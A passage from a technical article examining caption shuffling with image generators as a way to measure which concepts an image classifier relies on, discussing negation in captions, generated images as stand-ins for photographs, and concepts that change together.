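where L measures success, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their experiments Jabbour and colleagues use the AUROC, which compares pairs of pictures and so has to be computed on the whole set at once.

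Each concept was shuffled 500 times for simple drawings of coloured shapes, and 25 times for photographs and chest X-rays. With 1,000 captions and 15 concepts, even 25 shuffles per concept require 25 × 15 × 1,000 = 375,000 new pictures. But the pictures depend only on the captions and the generator, so an analyst can reuse them to test a second classifier.

### One shuffle of "chair"

Suppose a classifier gives each picture a score for "dining room", and the analyst has four captions. The chair column starts as 1, 1, 0, 0, and a shuffle changes it to 0, 1, 1, 0.

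| Label | Caption before | Score | Caption after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining room | 1 dining table, 1 chair | 0.90 | 1 dining table | 0.25 |
| Dining room | 1 dining table, 1 chair, 1 bowl | 0.80 | 1 dining table, 1 chair, 1 bowl | 0.85 |
| Other | 1 bed, 1 book | 0.20 | 1 bed, 1 book, 1 chair | 0.70 |
| Other | 1 couch, 1 tv | 0.30 | 1 couch, 1 tv | 0.35 |

Before the shuffle, both dining rooms score higher than both other rooms, so the AUROC is 1. Afterwards, the dining room without a chair scores lower than both other rooms, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. The drop for chairs in this shuffle is therefore 0.5.

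The second and fourth captions stayed the same, but their scores changed slightly because the generator started from new random noise and drew different rooms. These changes mostly cancel out over many captions and repeated shuffles. As when shuffling values in a table, the labels stay in place, even if a person would label a new picture differently.

The row cᵢ records only whether a chair is present, but the caption also gives the number of chairs. If the analyst moves an entry such as "4 chair" from one caption to another, the number moves too. A room that has chairs both before and after the shuffle may then be pictured with four chairs instead of one. A drop in performance would therefore reflect both the number of chairs and their presence.

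### Why the baseline uses generated pictures

The drop compares aⱼ with the classifier's performance on pictures generated from the unshuffled captions, rather than with its performance on the real photographs, which Jabbour and colleagues call a. The generator invents whatever the captions leave out, such as the wallpaper. If the classifier made some use of wallpaper, it loses that help on every generated picture, shuffled or not. Comparing two generated sets keeps this loss out of the drop.

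For example, a classifier might have an AUROC of 0.93 on photographs and 0.87 on pictures generated from the original captions. Shuffling chairs lowers the second figure to 0.80, and shuffling books leaves it at 0.87. The drops from the generated baseline are therefore 0.07 for chairs and 0 for books. An analyst who used the photographs as the baseline would get drops of 0.13 and 0.06, and would wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on books.

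The choice of baseline cannot change the ranking of concepts, because it shifts every concept's drop by the same amount. It does affect how large each drop is and whether it differs from zero.

### What makes a concept permutable

Jabbour and colleagues' method relies on three testable assumptions. First, the concept must be permutable, meaning that it can be added to or removed from a caption without contradicting the rest of the text. Second, the classifier must perform similarly on the photographs and on images generated from their original captions (effective generation). Third, shuffling one concept must leave the other concepts in the generated images unchanged (independent permutation).

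Shuffling a concept across captions requires a correct record of which images contain it, a way of writing its absence that the generator will follow, and surrounding text that makes sense whether the concept is present or absent. Bare lists of objects meet all three requirements fairly easily. COCO's photographs come with descriptions written by people and labels for 80 kinds of object, but Jabbour and colleagues discarded the descriptions. They shuffled 15 of the 80 objects, including chairs, beds, laptops and sinks, that each appear in more than 5% of the data.

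They then trained Stable Diffusion further on about 107,000 photographs, each captioned with a list of its labelled objects. "Chair" appeared in a caption when, and only when, the photograph had a labelled chair, so the generator could learn that a list without "chair" describes a scene without chairs. An analyst can then remove the chairs by deleting the word.

### What people leave out of captions

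In ordinary captions, a missing word is much weaker evidence that the object is missing from the photograph. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) roughly measured this using 500 photographs in which annotators had labelled nearly everything. The average photograph contained 8.04 main objects, and the average caption mentioned 2.7 of them.

Pooling several captions helps only partly. In *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015) compared COCO's object labels with the five sentences written for each photograph, counting an object as mentioned if any of the five included it. Even so, people mentioned the most neglected of the 73 kinds of object only about half as often as it appeared. For many kinds, most of the unmentioned objects were small or medium-sized.

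People also leave things out because they are expected, not just because they are small. Misra and colleagues give an example in which people described a yellow scooter as yellow but did not mention the color of a bunch of yellow bananas, because people expect bananas to be yellow. Similarly, people expect chairs in a dining room, so a person may well write "a family eating dinner" without mentioning them.

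Suppose 400 of 1,000 photographs of rooms contain chairs, but only 200 of their captions mention them. An analyst who assumes that a room has no chairs unless its caption mentions them would mislabel 200 rooms, or 25% of the 800 whose captions omit the word. A generator trained on these captions would learn to draw chairs in about a quarter of the pictures whose captions omit them, and more often if the caption describes a meal. Deleting "chair" from a caption would then leave chairs in the picture most often for dining rooms, where the classifier is most likely to rely on them, so the measured importance of chairs would be too low.

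Misra and colleagues offer one way to recover the missing information. They train a network to make two estimates for each word: whether the concept is visible, and whether a person would mention it. If y is 1 when the caption mentions the concept, and z is 1 when the concept is visible in image I, then

P(y = 1 | I) = P(y = 1 | z = 1, I) P(z = 1 | I) + P(y = 1 | z = 0, I) P(z = 0 | I).

For the bananas, the network might estimate a 0.95 chance that yellow is visible and a 0.10 chance that a person would mention it if it is. If people never mention a colour that is absent, the chance of a mention is 0.095. The network can correctly predict a caption that omits yellow while still giving a high probability that yellow is visible. Training uses captions as its only labels. An analyst could use these estimates to turn captions into fuller lists of visible concepts, but any mistakes would carry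 over into the shuffle.

### Why writing "no chair" is unreliable

If leaving the chair out of a caption is ambiguous, the caption could say "no chair" instead. But captions rarely contain such phrases, so models see few examples of them. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the ordinary rules of conversation. Someone who describes a photograph of a dog and a cat has no reason to add that there are no parrots.

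They searched for negating words in LAION-2B, a collection of web images and captions used to train open versions of CLIP, and found them in 0.8% of captions. After checking a sample by hand, they estimated that only 0.1% of captions describe a visible absence. The estimate for COCO's sentences was also 0.1%. By comparison, the word "black" alone is in 3.2% of LAION captions. Collecting more captions of the same kind does not change these proportions, but Kamath and colleagues found that annotators write about absences when instructed to.

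Models that match images and text handle negation very poorly. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduces NegBench, a benchmark of 79,000 examples in 18 task variations, covering photographs, videos and medical images. In one task, a model picks the correct description of an image from four options, so guessing gives 25%. Most versions of CLIP scored close to that, and the best result was 39%. Models with seven times as many parameters did no better.

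On one set of photographs, CLIP was right 82% of the time when the correct answer named an object in the picture, but only 3% of the time, far worse than guessing, when the correct answer said an object was absent. CLIP gives "a dog" and "no dog" nearly the same vector, so for a picture of a dog it tends to rank "This image does not include a dog" above a true statement about an absent cat. When Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on millions of captions that mention absent objects, its accuracy on COCO photographs rose from 39.2% to 54.4%.

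Research in 2026 has improved matching a good deal without retraining CLIP. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, avoid asking CLIP about "no chair" at all. They measure the evidence e for "chair" and compute the score for "no chair" as

2c − e,

where c is a reference level that separates weak evidence from strong. If c is 0.20, an image with chair evidence of 0.30 scores 0.10 for "no chair", and an image with evidence of 0.10 scores 0.30. This approach raised CLIP's accuracy on the COCO questions from 39.3% to 70.3%. A version that also compares the four options with one another reached 78.7%. Pokhrel and colleagues caution that weak evidence of a chair does not prove absence, since the chair may be small or partly hidden.

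Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, used the same idea as concept vectors to look for negation inside CLIP's text network. They had a language model write negated versions of 4,000 captions, then fitted a flat boundary between the originals and the negated versions. At one of the middle layers, the boundary separated new captions with at least 99% accuracy. Moving the activations towards the negated side also changed which images CLIP retrieved, which suggests that the boundary reflects more than the presence of words such as "no". In simple searches, the top image was correct 54.3% of the time, up from 44.9%.

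Many image generators use CLIP's text network, but improving how CLIP matches captions to pictures does not guarantee that these generators will produce better pictures. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026), in *NegT2IBench*, replaced the text network in an early version of Stable Diffusion with one trained on negation. The share of correct pictures rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. The two runs also used different settings for how strongly the text steers the picture, so the comparison is not exact, but it gives little reason to expect that the replacement helps much.

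Newer generators have the same problem. Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026), in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, tested six of them with pairs of prompts, such as one that places an ambulance on a country road and one that says no ambulance is there. People who judged pictures from two of the generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image, could still see what the prompt had ruled out in 87.3% of the pictures.

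Gautam and colleagues also scored all six generators automatically, by subtracting the evidence for the concept in the negated picture from the evidence in the ordinary one. A perfect generator would score 1. The three generators with public weights scored below 0.04, and the best commercial one, GPT-Image-1.5, scored 0.09. These scores are probably too harsh, since the rate of full success was higher when people judged the pictures, but failure was much more common by either measure. The three generators with public weights did worst on phrases such as "no streetlights" and better when a word was replaced with its opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean".

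Elfatairy and colleagues tested negated properties and positions, not missing objects. Across eleven generators, prompts such as "a red cup" succeeded 85.0% of the time, and prompts such as "a non-red cup" 31.3% of the time. A generator that picked at random from the benchmark's ten colours would avoid red 90% of the time. Naming a colour therefore seems to make it more likely to appear, even when the prompt forbids it. If the same happens with objects, writing "no chair" could add chairs to rooms that would otherwise have none, and the shuffle would compare two sets of rooms with chairs.

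Neither benchmark includes prompts that leave the concept out, so they do not show how much better omission works. Omission at least keeps the unwanted word out of the prompt. Many diffusion programs also have a separate field, called a negative prompt, that steers the picture away from whatever is entered there without relying on how the generator processes the word "no". An analyst could enter "chair" in this field, but would also have to do so for the original captions without chairs. Otherwise the two sets of pictures would differ in how they were generated as well as in their chairs.

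Negation can also cause errors when an analyst checks the pictures with a model that answers questions about images. In *NegVQA*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) found that the best of 20 such models answered 92.2% of ordinary questions correctly but only 72.7% of the negated versions. To check that a picture has no chair, it is safer to ask "Is there a chair?" and look for the answer "no".

### Text that contradicts the new value

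For chest X-rays, Jabbour and colleagues mark absence differently, by putting codes before the radiologist's report. For example, "Age: 1, BMI: 0, Sex: 1" means that the patient is over 60, has a body mass index (a measure of weight relative to height) of 30 or less, and is female. They train the generator on captions in this form. A 0 is as explicit as a 1, and both appear many times in the training captions, so the generator doesn't have to infer absence from a missing mention or the word "no".

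The rest of the caption is harder to control. The report might describe an 84-year-old woman with a cough. If the shuffle changes her age code to 0, the caption gives two incompatible ages. In training, the code and the report agreed, so the generator never had to learn which one to follow. Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

If the generator follows the report instead of the changed code, the X-ray still shows an old chest and the classifier's output barely changes. If 30% of reports give the patient's age and the generator always follows them, about 30% of the changed codes would have no effect, and the classifier would seem to rely on age less than it does. Contradictory text could also produce a distorted X-ray that changes the classifier's output for reasons unrelated to age, which would make age look more important than it is.

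Ordinary sentences create similar conflicts. Deleting "on chairs" from "two people sitting on chairs at a table" leaves two people who still need something to sit on, so the generator will probably add chairs anyway. Entries in a bare list do not depend on one another in this way, though detailed entries can. In the captions for the coloured shapes, each entry gives a position, so a red circle moved to a new caption may overlap a blue rectangle. This caused no problems in practice, because the generator did not follow the positions and the classifiers did not use them.

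A caption can be unusual without being contradictory. Adding a bed to a list that describes a restaurant makes the room odd but still possible. Such captions meet the condition for shuffling, even if the generator or the classifier handles them badly.

### Concepts that cannot be shuffled as they stand

Some concepts cannot be shuffled separately because of how they relate to others on the list. A room with a chair has furniture, so an analyst who lists both "chair" and "furniture" has to shuffle them together or drop one. Wall colours exclude one another, but shuffling "red walls" and "blue walls" as separate entries can give one room both. A single entry for wall colour, with several possible values, avoids this. A relation such as "chair left of the table" makes sense only in captions that include both objects, so the analyst can shuffle it only among those.

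Shuffling fails for other concepts because nobody recorded them. COCO has no label for chandeliers, so a photograph may contain a chandelier that is missing from its list. To include chandeliers, the analyst would have to label the photographs, by hand or with a model, and retrain the generator on the longer lists.

Contradictions in free text are the hardest to remove. Using only the codes would eliminate them, but Jabbour and colleagues keep the full report because its detail allows the generator to produce high-quality X-rays. A compromise would be to delete only the phrases that reveal the patient's age from both the original and the shuffled captions, so that both sets lose the same information. An analyst could then test whether any such phrases remain by training a program to predict the age code from the rest of the report. If it succeeds, the analyst needs to check the phrases it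 uses by hand. Some will state the age outright and must be deleted, while others will describe worn joints or hardened arteries, which are more common in older patients but do not contradict a code of 0.

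## Whether generated images can stand in for photographs

Jabbour and colleagues measure every drop in performance on generated pictures. These drops show how the classifier behaves on photographs only if it performs about as well on pictures generated from the original captions as on the photographs, a condition called effective generation.

This assumption is still needed when generated pictures are the baseline. If the generator draws books as brown smudges, the classifier cannot use them before or after the shuffle. Shuffling books then has no effect on performance, even if the classifier relies on them heavily in photographs.

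### Two tests

The first test is the size of a − a′, the gap between the classifier's performance on the photographs and on the unshuffled generated pictures. Jabbour and colleagues reject the assumption if the gap is large. If it is small, they run a second test, which compares how well the concept classifier h detects each concept in the two sets of pictures. For concept j, the difference is

(1/N) Σᵢ Lⱼ(cᵢⱼ, h(xᵢ)) − (1/N) Σᵢ Lⱼ(cᵢⱼ, h(g(cᵢ))),

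where xᵢ is photograph i, cᵢⱼ is 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it does not, and Lⱼ measures success at detecting the concept. If h detects books with an AUROC of 0.90 in photographs and 0.60 in generated pictures, the difference of 0.30 exposes the smudges.

The tests catch different faults. A classifier that ignores books would pass the first test despite the smudges. A generator might draw every listed object well but get the lighting wrong, which only the first test could detect.

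A poor result on the second test can also come from errors in h. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on making generators follow their prompts, GPT-5.5 reviewed 227 generated pictures that an older automatic checker had marked as failures and rated 190 of them correct. People therefore need to look at some of the pictures before attributing a poor result to the generator.

### Results on shapes and scenes

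Jabbour and colleagues first ran these tests with 100 classifiers on simple drawings of coloured shapes. The classifiers' median AUROC was 0.99 on the real drawings and 0.91 on the generated ones, where the middle half scored between 0.84 and 0.94. The concept classifier detected every shape almost perfectly in the real drawings, but its AUROC on the generated ones ranged from 0.88 for blue circles to 0.97 for red circles.

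They accepted these results because no AUROC fell by more than 0.12 and all stayed above 0.88. The second claim cannot be true of the 100 classifiers, since a quarter of them scored 0.84 or less. Those scores also cast doubt on the first claim, because a drop from the median of 0.99 to 0.84 would be 0.15.

The tests on COCO photographs covered two groups of classifiers. Fifteen had learned from data in which one object, such as a couch, always coincided with the label. These lost between 0 and 0.09, and all passed. The other six were ordinary scene classifiers, and only three passed, evidently the three that lost less than 0.10. The last column of the table shows how much of its advantage over guessing (an AUROC of 0.5) each classifier lost.

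| Scene | AUROC on photographs | AUROC on generated pictures | Fall | Advantage over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.05 | 21% |
| Cultural | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 33% |
| Home or hotel | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 24% |
| Shopping and dining | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.11 | 28% |
| Sports and leisure | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 34% |
| Transportation | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.13 | 33% |

The second test gave much better results for the same scenes, with detection of the 15 listed objects falling by at most 0.03. The difference is surprising because the scene classifiers compute their answers only from the scores for those 15 objects. Concept leakage, described earlier, is a likely explanation. In photographs of restaurants, the score for "cup" may also reflect dim light or a tiled floor. The caption "2 person, 3 cup" mentions neither, so the generated image can include the cups but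 lose that extra information.

### How large a gap to accept

Jabbour and colleagues give no rule for when a gap is too large. They accepted gaps of up to 0.12 for shapes but only gaps below 0.10 for scenes. Five of the six scene classifiers would have passed under the limit used for shapes, and none would have passed under a limit of 0.04, the largest gap among the chest X-ray classifiers.

A fixed limit also favours weak classifiers, because they start with a smaller advantage over guessing. The "cultural" classifier lost a third of that advantage and passed, while the "shopping and dining" classifier lost 28% and failed.

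A more useful limit would depend on the drops the analyst wants to compare. Suppose the gap is 0.09, entirely because the generator draws books badly. Shuffling books might then lower the AUROC by 0.09 in the photographs but not at all in the generated pictures. An error of that size could reverse the order of two concepts with drops of 0.04 and 0.10, but it would matter little if one concept had a drop of 0.40 and the rest were near zero.

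### Why missing lung lesions did not stop the X-ray test

Jabbour and colleagues trained three pneumonia classifiers on chest X-rays, each relying heavily on age, body mass index or sex. Their AUROC was 0 to 0.04 lower on generated X-rays than on real ones. (The figures for age and body mass index are swapped between the paper and its supplement, but the range is the same.) The concept classifier also detected all three characteristics well in generated X-rays, with its AUROC falling by no more than 0.05.

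Results were worse for signs of disease. Jabbour and colleagues report that detection fell by as much as 0.31 for lung lesions, from 0.95 to 0.64, and by 0.23 for pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Their detailed results show a fall of at most 0.17 for pneumothorax, but falls of 0.23 and 0.24 for atelectasis (loss of air in part of a lung), so the paper's text may have named the wrong condition. Detection of fractures also fell by up to 0.20.

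The researchers went ahead because the pneumonia classifiers still performed well. They think a classifier that correctly labels X-rays with no recognisable lesions cannot be relying on lesions. They add that lesions need no separate baseline, because nobody shuffles or ranks them.

The argument about the baseline is sound, but the one about reliance fails when a second cue makes lesions unnecessary. For example, suppose a classifier gives 2 points if the patient is over 60 and 1 point for a lesion. In the test X-rays, half of the patients have pneumonia, and they are the only ones over 60. Lesions appear in 60% of the patients with pneumonia and 20% of the others. The AUROC is 1 whether or not the generator draws the lesions, because every patient with pneumonia scores at least 2 and every other patient scores at most 1.

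The lesions affect the AUROC only after the analyst shuffles age. If the generator draws them correctly, they keep the AUROC at 0.60, so the drop for age is 0.40. If it does not, the AUROC falls to 0.50 and the drop is 0.50. The missing lesions, which the first test doesn't detect, therefore make age look more important than it is. This objection undermines the exact size of the drop, but not the modest conclusion Jabbour and colleagues draw, that each classifier relies on the characteristic in some way.

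It makes little difference here whether the generator failed to draw the lesions or the concept classifier failed to detect them. The pneumonia classifiers take their input from the concept classifier, so they get no information about anything it misses.

### Equal performance for different reasons

A generator can pass both tests and still give a misleading result if it exaggerates a crude cue that the classifier also uses. Suppose a classifier recognises dining rooms by the vertical slats of chair backs and by small details of a laid table, such as glasses and cutlery. In photographs, tables hide many of the chairs, so the slats contribute much less than the tableware.

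The generator draws every chair mentioned in a caption facing the viewer, with bold, evenly spaced slats. It omits or blurs glasses and cutlery because the captions do not list them. The clearer slats happen to offset the missing tableware, so the classifier's AUROC is 0.90 on both the photographs and the generated images. The concept classifier detects the chairs easily because it has also learned to rely on slats.

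When the analyst shuffles chairs in the generated pictures, the AUROC falls by 0.40, from 0.90 to 0.50, because those pictures contain no other useful cue. If someone could shuffle the chairs in the photographs themselves, the AUROC might fall by only 0.08, to 0.82, because the classifier could still use the tableware. The analyst would then have overstated the classifier's reliance on chairs by a factor of five.

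An analyst could check for distortions in the generated pictures by comparing the scores of dining rooms with and without chairs, first in the photographs and then in the generated pictures. Both sets share the same captions, so chairs should appear with tables and beds equally often in each. If the average score is 0.05 higher with chairs in the photographs but 0.50 higher with chairs in the generated pictures, the generator has probably exaggerated something about chairs.

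### Real and generated examples of 41 concepts

In *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026), Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano looked for such differences inside the classifiers. They collected 3,860 real images of 41 concepts, including textures such as "striped", materials such as "metal" and subjects such as "guitarist". They then generated 200 images of each concept with each of three models, Flux 1.1 Schnell, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and GPT-Image-1.

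In each of four standard classifiers, a concept had two vectors, one computed from the real images and the other from the generated ones. Each vector was the average activation for the concept's images minus the average for unrelated images. If the classifier responded to both kinds of image alike, the cosine of the two vectors would be near 1. The average cosine was 0.54 for both Flux and GPT-Image-1 and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion. For "guitarist" it was between 0.70 and 0.82, but for "cast iron" it was between 0.16 and 0.31.

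These averages are hard to judge without knowing how well two sets of real photographs would agree. When Ramaswamy and colleagues compared vectors from ADE20K and Pascal, as described earlier, the average cosine was below 0.1. They fitted their vectors differently, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but vectors from two sets of real photographs can clearly have a middling cosine too.

The evidence that generated images vary less than real ones is stronger. Astolfi and colleagues split the images of each concept into random groups and computed a vector from each group. The vectors from generated images were more similar to one another than those from real images, whatever the group size. The average CLIP similarity between images of the same concept was also higher for generated images (between 0.86 and 0.91) than for real ones (0.74).

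Some of this sameness may come from the prompts. Astolfi and colleagues used one fixed prompt for all objects and another for all textures. The object prompt specified natural lighting, a clearly visible object and few background distractions, and the texture prompt specified a close-up. Prompts that described a cluttered kitchen or a half-hidden guitar might have produced more varied images.

Astolfi and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a concept from a photograph. They used GPT-Image-1 to edit photographs of related classes, for example by removing the grass around golf balls, and measured how much the concept's importance score fell. It fell by 0.031 on average with vectors from real images, but by only 0.013 to 0.016 with vectors from generated ones. Both calculations used the same edited photographs, so the difference must come from the images that defined the concept. However,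 most of the changes were close to zero, and they varied widely between concepts.

The results from Astolfi and colleagues are only indirect evidence about caption shuffling, which does not use concept vectors. They also used the generators as they were, whereas Jabbour and colleagues trained theirs further on the relevant kind of picture. Still, the vectors suggest that a generated picture of metal can affect a classifier differently from a photograph of metal, even if the classifier labels both correctly.

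### Whether newer generators narrow the gap

Classifiers label pictures from newer generators more accurately, but those pictures do not necessarily resemble photographs more closely in other ways.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the classifier. *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) tested 17 classifiers trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. The test used images generated by FLUX.2, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image, all released in late 2025.

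| Classifier | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on generated pictures | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 98.5% | 96.7% | 1.8 |
| Swin-Base | 98.8% | 96.9% | 2.0 |
| DenseNet-201 | 96.1% | 94.2% | 1.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 94.1% | 86.4% | 7.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 93.7% | 84.7% | 8.9 |
| MobileNetV2 | 94.1% | 85.0% | 9.1 |

The drops were mostly smaller for classifiers pretrained on ImageNet, which is larger and more varied. This may explain why DenseNet-201 did so much better than DenseNet-121, a smaller network of the same design. An analyst therefore has to check a generator separately for each classifier. The test was also fairly easy, because shrinking the images to 32 × 32 pixels removes most of the fine detail where generators make mistakes.

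Some classifiers do better on generated images than on photographs. *Dataset Creation for Visual Entailment using Generative AI* (2025) reports this for a model that judges whether a sentence follows from an image. The model was trained on photographs, so it probably did better on the generated images because they were easier.

In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) compared thirteen image generators released between 2022 and 2025. A classifier trained on photographs labelled pictures from newer generators more accurately. But classifiers trained on generated pictures and tested on photographs did worse when the pictures came from newer generators. With only class names as prompts, training on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) gave 45.5% accuracy, while training on pictures from Qwen-Image (2025) gave 9.9%. Training on photographs gave 73.0%.

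They explain the two results by a loss of variety. The newer pictures cluster around a few typical, attractive examples, often with the main object in the centre and a plain or blurred background. Much like the exaggerated chairs in the thought experiment, each picture is easy to recognise, but the set lacks the hidden, cropped and awkward examples found in real photographs.

Generated images also still lack some of the fine detail in photographs. Most of these generators work on a compressed version of the image. To isolate the effect of compression, Adamkiewicz and colleagues compressed and expanded real photographs without generating anything, then trained a classifier on the fine detail that was left. Its accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 51.6% to 37.6% with the compressor from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and to 37.7% with the one from Flux, released two years later. Compression could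 therefore remove the main cue for a classifier that identifies fabrics by their weave, regardless of the caption.

Other networks can easily detect the remaining differences. In *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026), a network distinguished photographs from generated pictures with very high confidence, even though four current generators had made the pictures from descriptions of the same photographs. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a network identified with 100% accuracy which generator had made a picture, even after strong random changes to the colours.

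Generated images may still stand in for photographs even if a specially trained detector can tell them apart, because the classifier under study may not respond to the differences the detector finds. In *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025), a network trained to tell real pictures from generated ones was more than 98% accurate, but the two kinds overlapped considerably in the activations of an ordinary classifier.

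For chest X-rays, newer generators seem to have narrowed the gap between generated and real images. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, trained a generator called ChexGen on about 960,000 X-rays paired with text. They then generated X-rays from the reports of 3,500 patients outside its training data and compared a classifier's disease scores on each patient's real and generated X-rays. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.45 and 0.21 for two earlier generators.

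Comparing pairs of pictures is stricter than comparing two AUROCs, because errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out. A correlation of 0.59 means the scores on real X-rays account for only about a third of the variation in the scores on generated ones. Even an ideal generator would produce a correlation below 1, because a report doesn't describe everything in an X-ray.

Results on real and generated images matched better when averaged over groups of patients. Ji and colleagues tested a classifier on real and generated X-rays and found that it did worst on patients aged 66 or over in both sets. Its performance on the two sets had a correlation of 0.93 across age groups. This is encouraging for a hospital that wants to know whether a classifier treats older patients differently, but it does not establish that the classifier uses the same signs of age in both sets.

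X-ray generators also produce good training data. In *JustLLMGRPO* (2026), a classifier trained on generated X-rays had an average AUROC of 0.746 on real ones, compared with 0.731 for a classifier trained on real X-rays. *CheXGenBench* (2025) reports that training on images from an earlier generator matched or beat training on real ones for 10 of 13 findings. Both results concern training a new classifier, whereas effective generation concerns an existing one. The ImageNet results show that success with one does not guarantee success with the other.

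Loss of variety is a particular risk when shuffling bare lists of concepts. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that newer generators produced much more varied pictures from detailed captions than from class names, and a caption such as "1 dining table, 4 chair" is nearly as short as a class name. Jabbour and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion further, which should have taught it some of the variety that the lists leave out. A current generator without that training might produce a smaller gap on the first test but a less accurate estimate of what the classifier relies on.

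## Whether only the shuffled concept changes

The last of the three assumptions behind caption shuffling, independent permutation, is that changing one concept in the captions doesn't change the other concepts in the pictures. If deleting one word changes several things in a picture, the results can mislead an analyst even when the generator draws every listed object well.

Despite its name, the assumption allows concepts to be correlated in the photographs. Couches and televisions usually occur together, but Jabbour and colleagues argue that this is no obstacle, because if a classifier relies on only one of two correlated features, shuffling will identify which one. In a table, shuffling the television column cannot alter the couch column, but in pictures the argument holds only if the generator can draw a couch without a television. The more often the two occur together, the fewer examples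 of one alone there are in the generator's training data, so the extrapolation problem described earlier for tables can affect the generator as well as the classifier.

### A drop credited to the wrong object

Suppose the captions describe the rooms from the earlier example. Half list a couch, half list a television, and 90% list both or neither. A picture counts as a living room if its original caption lists a couch. The classifier detects couches perfectly and ignores televisions, but the faulty generator draws a couch only if the caption also lists a television.

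Before any shuffle, one living room in ten loses its couch this way, and the AUROC is 0.95. Shuffling the televisions leaves half of the living rooms without a television in their captions. These rooms also lose their couches, and the AUROC falls to 0.75. The television therefore gets an importance of 0.20, even though the classifier doesn't use it.

| Shuffled concept | Fall in AUROC, sound generator | Fall in AUROC, faulty generator |
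|---|---|---|
| Couch | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Television | 0 | 0.20 |

The fault also halves the importance of couches. When the analyst shuffles couches, the televisions stay in place and determine which rooms can show a couch, so the pictures still carry some information about the label.

The tests of effective generation would barely reveal the problem, since the AUROC on unshuffled captions is only 0.05 below its value on photographs. Captions with a couch and no television are rare until the shuffle makes them common.

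### The test and its results

To catch such faults, Jabbour and colleagues run the concept classifier on the pictures generated before and after each shuffle, and compare its predictions with the original lists of concepts. The AUROC for the shuffled concept should fall towards 0.5, because the pictures now show that concept in randomly chosen rooms. If it barely falls, the generator has failed to make the edit. The AUROC for every other concept should stay the same. In the example, the check would expose the fault because shuffling televisions would lower the AUROC for couches from 0.95 to 0.75.

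The coloured shapes passed, but they were the easiest possible case. Each of the six shapes appeared in a drawing with a probability of one half, regardless of what else the drawing contained, so the generator had no associations to learn.

The COCO photographs are a better test because their objects do occur together. Jabbour and colleagues report only minimal changes in the detection of unshuffled objects for the 15 classifiers that each relied on one object. The six ordinary scene classifiers also passed, including the three that had failed the test of effective generation. Two of the 15 single-object classifiers provide a further check. Both recognise homes and hotels, one by people and the other by televisions. Shuffling televisions reduced the performance of only the one that relied on televisions. The other would also have done worse if people had disappeared along with the televisions.

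The training probably helped. Jabbour and colleagues adapted their generator in 1.34 million steps of 64 pictures each, or about 800 passes through the training photographs, always with a full list of labelled objects. An off-the-shelf generator has had no such training in matching each word to its own object.

When Jabbour and colleagues shuffled age, sex or body mass index in the X-ray experiments, the concept classifier's performance also changed for signs such as lung opacity (an area that looks whiter than it should) and lung lesions. They therefore urge caution, because a pneumonia classifier may rely on the shuffled characteristic only through signs correlated with it.

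The test cannot show why those results changed. The generator may draw more opacities in older patients because older patients had more of them in the training X-rays. Or the concept classifier may use age as a clue to opacity, in which case its predictions would change even if the opacity did not. A report that contradicts the new age code could also distort the image.

Some of the apparently stable results are also weak evidence. Before any shuffle, the concept classifier's AUROC for atelectasis on generated X-rays was only 0.57 or 0.58, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. It had almost no room to get worse, so it could not show whether shuffling age had changed this sign.

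### Why one word brings other things with it

Generators learn from photographs in which things occur together, so when a prompt names one thing, they also produce the things that usually appear with it. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives the example of a prompt for a horse, which consistently produces a rider too. Huberman, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts*, note that "a duck" almost always produces water, and "a polar bear" snow.

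Huberman and colleagues traced such associations with attention maps, which show the parts of a picture that each word influences. In "a howling wolf", the maps linked "howling" to the wolf's mouth and to the moon. They linked "dragon" to flames in a prompt that didn't mention fire. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger effect, and the generator did not replace the pen with a dart.

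They call this a contextual contradiction. A dart is compatible with writing, but the generator associates writing with pens, and a pen would displace the dart. Similarly, a caption with a couch and no television might contradict what the generator associates with "couch".

These associations take hold in the first denoising steps, which fix the layout and the broad areas of light and dark. Later steps cannot undo them. With the prompt "a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday", the image became a night scene with a moon almost at once. Huberman and colleagues got a midday scene by using "dog" and "bird" for the first steps and switching to "wolf" and "bat" afterwards.

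A standard technique called classifier-free guidance may strengthen the associations. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the caption c and once with an empty caption ∅, then uses

ε(∅) + ω(ε(c) − ε(∅)).

Guidance with ω = 5 multiplies the difference the caption makes to the estimate by five. If the word "television" makes a couch slightly more likely, guidance amplifies that effect too.

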